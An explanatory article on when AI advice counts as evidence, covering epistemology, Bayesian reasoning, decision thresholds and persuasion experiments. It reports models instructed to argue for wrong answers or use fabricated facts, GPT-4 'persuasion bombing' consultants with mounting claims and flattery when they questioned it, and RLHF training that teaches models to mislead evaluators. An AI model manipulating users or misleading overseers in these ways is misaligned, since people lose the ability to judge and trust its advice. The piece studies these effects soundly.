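# Evidential standards for AI-assisted decisions: telling persuasive text from real support

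## When advice from an AI system counts as evidence

An evidential standard for AI-assisted decisions is a rule about what support machine-generated advice needs before a person can reasonably act on it. Most such advice now comes from large language models (LLMs, or "models"), which developers train to predict text and then adjust to answer requests. Doctors, lawyers, officials and researchers consult these models in their daily work, and the models answer in clear, confident prose whether or not anything supports what they write. The subject draws on epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief), decision theory and the psychology of judgment.

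Suppose a patient who already takes one drug brings a pharmacist a prescription for another. The pharmacist asks an AI system about the pair and gets a polished answer that the two are safe together, with reasons set out under tidy headings. This raises three separate questions: whether the answer is true, whether it convinces the pharmacist, and whether the pharmacist is justified in believing it.

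If a pharmacist believes an AI system's answer about a pair of drugs because of its tidy headings, the belief is unjustified, and the patient is lucky if it happens to be true. If the pharmacist looks the pair up in a standard reference work and hits a misprint, the belief is false but justified. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) draws a similar line between reliance that a user has grounds for and reliance that a system's presentation merely induces, and goes on to propose its own standard. The patient's safety depends on whether the answer is true, but nobody at the counter can see that directly, so a standard can require only justification at the moment of decision.

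### Reliable sources and reasons a person can inspect

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Alvin Goldman gave one of the two main answers, reliabilism, in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman started from how people form beliefs. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from sight, memory or good reasoning, which produce mostly true beliefs, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking or guesswork, which produce many false ones. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified when a reliable process caused it. To be reliable, a process must produce true beliefs well over half the time, though the theory leaves the exact figure vague. The believer need not know that the process is reliable.

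Goldman added that an inference can justify a conclusion only if the beliefs it starts from are already justified. A pharmacist who reasons faultlessly from an unreliable dosage table therefore does not end up with a justified conclusion. Sanford Goldberg later extended the idea to beliefs people get from others, arguing that whether a hearer's belief is justified depends partly on how reliably the speaker arrived at it. By the same logic, when a pharmacist relies on an AI system's advice, the justification for the resulting belief depends on the system's reliability as well as on the pharmacist's own careful reading.

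Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 by imagining Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having such a power, or for or against the possibility of one. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. Reliabilism appears to make this belief justified, because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thought the belief was clearly unjustified, because to Norman it is no better than a hunch.

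The rival account is internalism. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes BonJour's definition, which requires that all the factors that justify a belief be cognitively accessible to the believer. For advice, this requires a reviewable basis, meaning grounds that the user can inspect and test. A pharmacist who trusts an excellent AI system with no evidence of its excellence is in much the same position as Norman.

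Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep something like a mental list of processes whose track records they approve of, and another of processes they distrust. Norman's belief seems unjustified to them because clairvoyance resembles the processes on the second list. Another reply, which Goldman sketched briefly, is that Norman has some initial justification, but other considerations defeat it. The first reply is more useful outside philosophy because it brings back evidence about track records, which a pharmacist or a pharmacy's management can collect.

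Internalism has its own problem, because hardly anyone can produce the reasons behind most of what they rely on. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts this and holds that members of a society share the work of justification. Engineers can safely apply the theorem of Pythagoras because somebody found a proof and others understood it. Hila argues that LLMs increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but cannot meet the internalist one, since they pass on information whose grounds people established beforehand. Hila also warns that users who settle for reliable answers will stop acquiring the understanding that this shared justification depends on, a prediction supported by argument rather than measurement. The claim that LLMs cannot meet the internalist standard does not settle the pharmacist's case, which depends on whether the pharmacist can reach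 the grounds. A system with no understanding could still supply the right page of the right reference work.

A reliability figure means little until someone specifies what it covers. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In an example from Conee and Feldman, a man named Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind his belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple in good light, and each has its own success rate. Similarly, the pharmacist might be described as asking an AI system a question, asking this particular model about drug interactions, or asking it about these two drugs in a patient with failing kidneys. A model can score 95% under the broadest description and badly under the narrowest. Philosophers have proposed several rules for picking the right description but haven't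 agreed on one. For practical purposes, then, reliability has to mean how often a source is right on questions of a given kind, under stated conditions. Those conditions include the date, because reliability can change over time. Frise has pointed out that weather forecasting is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, and a developer can replace the model behind a service overnight.

Checking a source only against its own outputs cannot show that it is reliable. Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though her method could never have counted against it. A pharmacist who tests an AI answer by asking the same system whether it is sure makes nearly the same mistake. The system might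 retract its answer, but the retraction would still come from the source in doubt. The pharmacist needs an independent check, one whose result does not depend on how convincing the system is.

### Taking a source at its word

Most of what a pharmacist knows about drugs comes from other people's statements, which philosophers call testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes three kinds of views on when to believe testimony. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless something indicates that it is false or unlikely to be true. Hybrid views require the hearer to have some modest reason for trust and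 the speaker to actually be reliable.

Critics of the presumptive right object that it permits gullibility. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt an anonymous blogger's claim, yet believing it on that basis alone looks irresponsible. Critics of reductionism point to small children, who learn from their parents long before they could check their parents' record, and to the traveller who asks a stranger for directions and seems entitled to follow them.

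Whether the presumption covers AI answers depends on why anyone thought it reasonable. Reid's reasons concerned human beings, who are disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. Nothing guarantees that those dispositions carry over to a text generator and its readers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes much further, claiming that an LLM can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it because it has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. Even if that premise is right, the conclusion goes too far for present purposes, since a thermometer has no beliefs either and people have excellent reasons to rely on a good one. The comparison does suggest that users need positive reasons to rely on AI advice, as they would with any unfamiliar instrument, and these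 are the sort of reasons that reductionists demand for all testimony.

Those reasons are hard for an outsider to find. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. He finds five possible sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

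An expert's arguments are of limited use to laypeople, who cannot tell whether many of the premises are true (Goldman calls such premises esoteric) and are badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Laypeople can still observe how experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification but is cautious about it, because a quick and smooth delivery can create the same impression. Skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have stylistic polish, which Goldman denies is a true indicator of expertise.

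A pharmacist who asks an AI system about a drug is better placed to judge the answer than most people who consult such systems. If the answer includes its grounds, the pharmacist can assess them directly because pharmacists are trained to read drug monographs, while a patient who asks the same question usually cannot.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence, and explains how someone with no expertise can check them. Few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it is. A layperson who watches a forecaster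 get such questions right repeatedly can infer that the forecaster has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Laypeople can judge repairs and medical treatments in the same way, for example by seeing whether a repaired car starts.

The method has limits with human experts. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions whether the approach reliably leads laypeople to better-justified judgments. An AI system's track record is easier to check, since a hospital can put a thousand settled questions to the same model in an afternoon and count the errors. The generality problem then returns in practice, because the count is evidence about the pharmacist's question only to the extent that the thousand questions resemble it.

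### How much a sign should move belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, puts a number on what any of these signs is worth. It takes its simplest form in odds. If the pharmacist thinks an answer 80% likely to be right, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4:1. The rule is then:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A sign that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that the claim is true.

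Suppose that a pharmacist uses a system whose answers are right 80% of the time, and that 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones are polished. Seeing that an answer is polished multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The odds rise from 4:1 to about 4.2:1, and the probability from 80% to about 81%. Now suppose that the pharmacist opens the cited source to see whether it supports the answer, and that 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass this check. Passing multiplies the original odds by 9.5, which raises them to 38:1 and the probability to about 97%. These figures are made up for illustration. Counting 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, gives the same results and also covers answers that are not polished or that fail the check.

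| What the pharmacist finds | Right answers | Wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished text | 760 | 180 | 1.06 | 81% |
| Clumsy text | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Source check passed | 760 | 20 | 9.5 | 97% |
| Source check failed | 40 | 180 | 0.06 | 18% |

Right answers are polished as often as they pass the source check. The two signs differ in value only because 180 wrong answers are polished, while just 20 pass the check. A pharmacist therefore learns very little from knowing that good answers are nearly always well written. Under these assumptions, clumsy writing is more informative than polish because it halves the odds that an answer is right, but only 60 answers in 1,000 are clumsy.

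A pharmacist might instead look for a second opinion and put the question to another model. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to work out what agreement of this sort is worth. Let X be the first source's endorsement of a claim and Y the second's. The ratio for both together is the product of two fractions:

[P(X if true) ÷ P(X if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) ÷ P(Y given X, if false)]

The first fraction measures how strongly X alone supports the claim. The second compares how likely the second source is to agree with the first when the first is right with how likely it is to agree when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees in every case, so that fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. A source that agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds none if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

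Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent sources is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A second source adds no support when the second fraction equals 1, but how often this happens with real sources is an empirical question. Two models that learned from much the same text may well share their mistakes, which would lower the fraction towards 1. A second answer has a better claim to count if it draws on a separate body of evidence, such as a database of reported interactions.

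### When belief is strong enough to act on

Whether 81% or 97% is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let p be the probability that the drugs are safe together. If the pharmacist dispenses and the claim is false, the patient suffers an interaction; call that cost 20. If the pharmacist refuses and the claim is true, the patient has a needless delay, at a cost of 1. On average, dispensing costs 20 × (1 − p) and refusing costs 1 × p. Dispensing is the better choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. In general:

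decision threshold = cost of acting on a false claim ÷ (that cost + cost of not acting on a true claim)

The source check raises the pharmacist's confidence past this threshold, but the polish does not. The threshold is odds of 20:1 and the pharmacist starts at 4:1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5. Reaching that ratio would take thirty independent signs, each as weak as polish.

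Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Their threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H ÷ (H + B), the formula above.

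Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a second threshold to determine when a further test is worthwhile. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat at once above the upper one, so a test can be worthwhile only between them. In the pharmacist's case, if checking the source takes no time or money, that range runs from about 68% to 99.7%. Below 68%, the odds would stay under 20:1 even if the check passed, and above 99.7%, they would not fall below 20:1 even if it failed. A check that takes time or money narrows the range from both ends. The pharmacist is at 80%, which is within the range, and should open the source.

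The formula depends on how harmful each error is judged to be, and Djulbegovic and colleagues identify two ways to get this wrong. The model assumes that harms and probabilities are independent, so a pharmacist who rates an interaction as less harmful because it is rare has counted the rarity twice. People also weigh harms differently. If a patient dreads the interaction twice as much as the figure of 20 allows, the threshold rises to 40/41, about 97.6%, and the source check, at 97.4%, is no longer enough. Doctors have not widely adopted the model, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those they use in practice. Still, it shows which disagreements are about evidence and which are about how bad an error would be.

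Using a threshold also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the person or system is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence should be true. A well-calibrated source can still be uninformative. If 80% of a system's answers are right, it could label every one "80% confident" and be perfectly calibrated, but the labels would not help the pharmacist tell the good answers from the bad.

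### Why fluent text persuades

Polish can sway people even if it is worth only a single percentage point as evidence. Psychologists attribute much of this effect to processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people judge a claim by its content and also by how easy it feels to process, and that they are more sensitive to the feeling than to its cause. Ease can be a reasonable clue, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But repetition and legible colour contrast also make a claim easier to process, and they have no bearing on whether it is true.

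Rhyme has a similar effect. In one experiment, some people rated the accuracy of the saying "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", while others rated a version that ended in "unmasks". The two mean the same thing, but on average people rated the rhyming one as more accurate.

The effect of repetition on belief, known as the illusory truth effect, has a much larger literature. In the classic experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered topics such as politics, sports and the arts, and few college students would have known whether they were true. People gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and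 did not change for the rest. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements as many as 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with more repetitions.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with null results appeared to be missing from the literature. After a correction for this, the average effect of repetition on truth ratings was 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60% of the time. The effect is modest and varied considerably between studies. Studies in the review also found that it persists when people have relevant knowledge or a reward for accuracy, so a pharmacist's training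 may not offer much protection. Repetition did not reliably raise truth ratings for wildly implausible statements.

These experiments used single sentences, so their results may not apply to a full page of advice. A competing explanation of the repetition results is that repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory. To the extent that this is correct, those results are weaker evidence about polish. The findings on rhyme and colour contrast involve no repetition, so they are more directly relevant to well-presented text.

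Relying on fluency can be reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that people seek out trustworthy company and reliable newspapers, so in ordinary life a familiar statement may well be more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. Expert prose was also informative because it was hard to produce. Until recently, anyone who wanted a clear and correctly pitched page on drug metabolism had to learn the pharmacology or pay someone who had. The signal was never perfect. Goldman notes, following the legal scholar Scott Brewer, that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for demeanour itself, as in the days of the sophists and in adversarial courts today. An LLM can now produce the same polished page at almost no cost, as easily for a false claim as for a true one, and training on human approval can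 make its errors sound as assured as its correct answers.

Readers who judge AI advice by habits learned from human advice can become overconfident. Suppose, again for illustration, that polished prose appeared in 60% of sound pharmacological advice from human authors and 20% of unsound advice, a likelihood ratio of 3. A pharmacist who was 80% confident in a piece of advice could then properly move to 92% on seeing that it was polished. If the pharmacist does the same with an AI system whose true ratio is 1.06, the evidence supports only 81%. If wrongly dispensing the drugs is ten times as bad as wrongly withholding them, the threshold for dispensing is about 91%, so the pharmacist would dispense them without enough evidence. Such habits can change. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the illusory truth effect reversed once participants had come to associate fluency with falsehood, and they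 conclude that prompting people to judge accuracy on first reading may weaken the effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A pharmacist can have this bias for years without harm if the system keeps being right. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, which researchers can count whenever they know the correct answers. They often contrast it with the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good automated advice after seeing the system make small errors. Karnatak and colleagues observe that such counts show whether people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, but don't show why they rely on it. A pharmacist who accepts a correct answer after reading the cited monograph gets the same score as one who accepts it because it has tidy headings.

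## Persuasion experiments: convincing arguments and accurate ones

An AI system's persuasiveness and accuracy are separate quantities, and researchers can measure both in the same conversation. The largest study to do so is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments in Britain with 19 LLMs and 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the participant count is 76,977.

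Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the scale. The researchers assigned models and instructions at random so they could compare the effects of each fairly.

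To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out every checkable factual claim, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. To check these automated results, they hired two professional fact-checkers to review 198 messages. GPT-4o's results correlated closely with theirs, at 0.87 for claim counts and 0.84 for accuracy scores. But all 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, and agreement might be lower for messages from the other models.

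### What made models more persuasive

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points in conversation, compared with 6.9 when people only read a 200-word message it had written. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36% to 42% of the original shift.

In the study, post-training (adjusting a model after its main training) raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting (the choice of written instructions) by as much as 27%. These are relative increases, and the absolute changes are smaller. The 51% is also a best case rather than a typical result.

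| Change | Effect without it (points) | Effect with it (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 8.6 | 11.8 | 36% |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness (two open models) | 7.3 | 9.6 | 32% |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 12.2 | 15% |
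| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 8.9 | 5% |

For the second row, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. The same technique added only 0.6 points to the commercial models' average of 9.8. Personal information made little difference however the researchers supplied it, although many people had feared it would make AI propaganda irresistible.

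About 81% of all claims were rated accurate, but the share was lower where models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer post-training of GPT-4o lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

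Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective settings would raise persuasion from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the estimate was 26.1 points. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the inaccurate share rose from 16% to 30%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 true claims instead of five.

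These models generally showed a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but there were exceptions. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the open models to imitate the most successful past conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate, with no reliable change in persuasiveness. Developers can apparently improve accuracy without making a model less persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness most reduced accuracy.

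### Apparent evidence and the time to check it

Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, was the best predictor of persuasion. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its uncertainty range was 0.09 to 0.99. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that all the experimental conditions produced, and for 75% among models with commercial post-training. Instructing models to supply facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

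This weakness is different from a preference for text that is easy to read. Participants were responding to statistics, examples and reported findings, which should change a person's mind if they are true. Like Goldman's layperson, they could not assess the premises they heard, but they were given dozens of them. The two influences can overlap. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the persuasiveness of AI messages was associated with readers' impressions of facts and logic, but also of a dispassionate voice.

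A follow-up by some of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of volume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. After further coaching, which included practice against the AI, 43 returning debaters trailed by 4.1 points.

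The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, dropped by almost 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. The restriction changed length and speed together, and slower replies gave people more time to think of objections, so the result does not prove that the drop in claims alone erased the AI's lead. Still, 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to check them.

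Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling models to use facts made no reliable difference overall to how persuasive they were. They gave seven models the fact-based instructions from the *Science* study, in experiments with 19,145 participants and two American policy questions. The instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to take some action were much more persuasive. Conversations in which the model admitted uncertainty or trade-offs were somewhat less persuasive.

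These last results are correlations, and Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were rather than counting claims. Their findings count against any general rule that telling a model to use evidence makes it more convincing. They are weaker evidence against the effect of volume, because the test with the slowed-down AI gave an experimental result on volume and their study has no equivalent.

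### Whether falsehood itself persuades

The *Science* study found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones, although someone who invents a statistic can make it as striking as they like. In a direct test, the researchers told a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use real information. This test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a broader comparison of conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive.

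Participants in the debater study barely noticed the difference between true and false claims. Across conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

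Arguments that contain more factual claims therefore also seem to be less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model prompted for more facts runs out of well-established ones, though none of these experiments tested that. Whatever the reason, if true and false claims persuade equally well, the fact that an argument persuaded someone is almost no evidence that it is accurate, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

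### From political opinions to questions with right answers

The 10-point effects can't be applied directly to a pharmacy or a law office. A change of political opinion isn't necessarily an error, since someone who has just heard fifteen true and relevant facts may be right to change their mind. Participants also had little to lose by agreeing, and the models were instructed to persuade them, which advisory tools normally are not. A pharmacist can look up a claim before anyone takes the drug.

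Two findings give some reason to expect the underlying difficulty to carry over, though. In the debater study, the AI still led human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little. The effect also extended to small real decisions. People who talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 15p more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional fundraisers.

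*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) provides better evidence about decisions because its questions had right and wrong answers and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. In the experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

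Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. This difference may be partly because people got about 70% right on their own, which left less room to raise their scores than to lower them.

| Quiz taker's situation | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
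|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.8 |
| Alone | 70.2% (no persuader) | 70.2% (no persuader) | 2.4 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how strong a quiz taker's final choice was as evidence that the chosen answer was right. With Claude, people chose the answer it argued for 82.4% of the time when that answer was right and 44.9% when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.8. People working alone chose any given answer 2.4 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Talking to a persuader who was right only half the time therefore made people's judgments slightly less informative, and the effect was larger with Claude than with the human persuaders.

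Persuasion can help users when the system is accurate. On these figures, Claude's advice would do more good than harm if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, and at 95% its users would average 81% correct instead of 70%. Actual users might respond differently to a system they knew to be reliable. Dialogue can also correct strongly held beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories. In both cases the researchers had pointed the model towards the truth beforehand, which a user who doesn't know the answer cannot do.

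In the follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised people's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones. It was better than the earlier human persuaders at misleading people, but no better at steering them towards the truth. This comparison is less secure because the humans had taken part in a separate experiment.

Both models lost influence as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost roughly a point with each question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards. Their own knowledge had given them an independent way to tell that Claude was wrong.

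People do much worse when they lack that knowledge. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, chose hard reasoning questions, on which people had averaged 47% in a preliminary test. Participants discussed five of the questions with a model that, in different groups, argued for the right answer on all of the first four, on half of them or on none. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon adjusted, trusting the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Participants who never learned the answers were still persuaded by the consistently wrong model 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one. Models were generally no more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, except with participants who were already very confident.

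Together, the two quiz studies suggest that conversation alone does not reveal how reliable a model is. Professionals often learn late, or never, whether advice was right. For example, a pharmacist who dispenses two drugs may not hear about an interaction that happens at home.

Liu and colleagues examined whether Claude's wording explained its persuasiveness. Its messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for humans, and required about eight years of schooling to read, compared with three and a half, so ease of reading does not explain the advantage. Their statistical analysis instead linked it to words of total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the debater study, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won. Neither study varied these words experimentally. The amount of output is a better-supported explanation, at least for political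 arguments, because researchers removed the AI's lead by restricting its output.

### When professionals question the model

In all of these experiments the model had instructions to persuade. A study at Boston Consulting Group looked at ordinary use, in which professionals asked for help and then tried to verify what they got. According to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers studied 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, and logged 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants in the study.

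The researchers describe an escalation they call persuasion bombing. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 repeated it with more statistics and supporting analysis. When they persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be thorough and open, but kept its conclusion. It responded to further challenges with a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly rapport. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the large volume of data included material that users had not requested and that could overwhelm their expert judgment.

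The first of these responses closely matches the political experiments. A consultant who asks the model for reasons receives more claims that also need checking, yet may still feel that the recommendation has survived scrutiny.

The study is much weaker evidence of harm than the controlled experiments. Walsh describes tactics but doesn't count how many consultants abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the business task had a correct answer and points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. He adds that a person asked to validate an answer would also defend it. This is a fair objection to the word "bombing", since a sound recommendation deserves a defence too. But if GPT-4 defends unsound recommendations as strongly as sound ones, its defence cannot help a consultant tell them apart.

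The researchers advise professionals to check facts outside the chat, which is sensible even if they have overstated the role of rhetoric. For the clothing brands, that would mean redoing the calculation from the company's sales figures. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. A company can test such a judge by giving it recommendations with faults the company already knows about.

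## Training on human approval: how models learn to sound right

When consultants at Boston Consulting Group expressed doubts, GPT-4 responded with more and more supporting material, though nobody had told it to persuade them. Part of the reason may be how developers train models to answer people. Learning to predict text produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer requests. One standard way to turn a base model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to give answers that people approve of.

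### From people's choices to a trained model

RLHF begins with a person reading two answers to the same request and picking the better one. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors type in a question, read answers from two models and vote. Developers also pay for this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

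People are too slow to judge every answer that training requires, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the usual design, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that people will choose answer A 73% of the time when A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

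The language model then writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody needs to check whether these answers are true, so truth affects the score only to the extent that it affected the human choices the reward model learned from.

Suppose a rater has one minute to compare two answers about a pair of drugs. One states flatly that they are safe together, and the other warns that there is little evidence for patients with failing kidneys. Checking a drug monograph may show that the first answer is wrong, but a rater without time to check may prefer it for its directness. The reward model then learns to score directness highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve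 flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Approval may be a fair guide to correctness until an algorithm optimizes for it. Training can then raise approval without raising accuracy when correct answers are harder to produce than convincing ones.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models misleading even when nobody intends it. Other researchers had made models misleading on purpose, by instructing them to deceive, planting flaws in their training or, as in the political experiments, selecting replies for persuasiveness.

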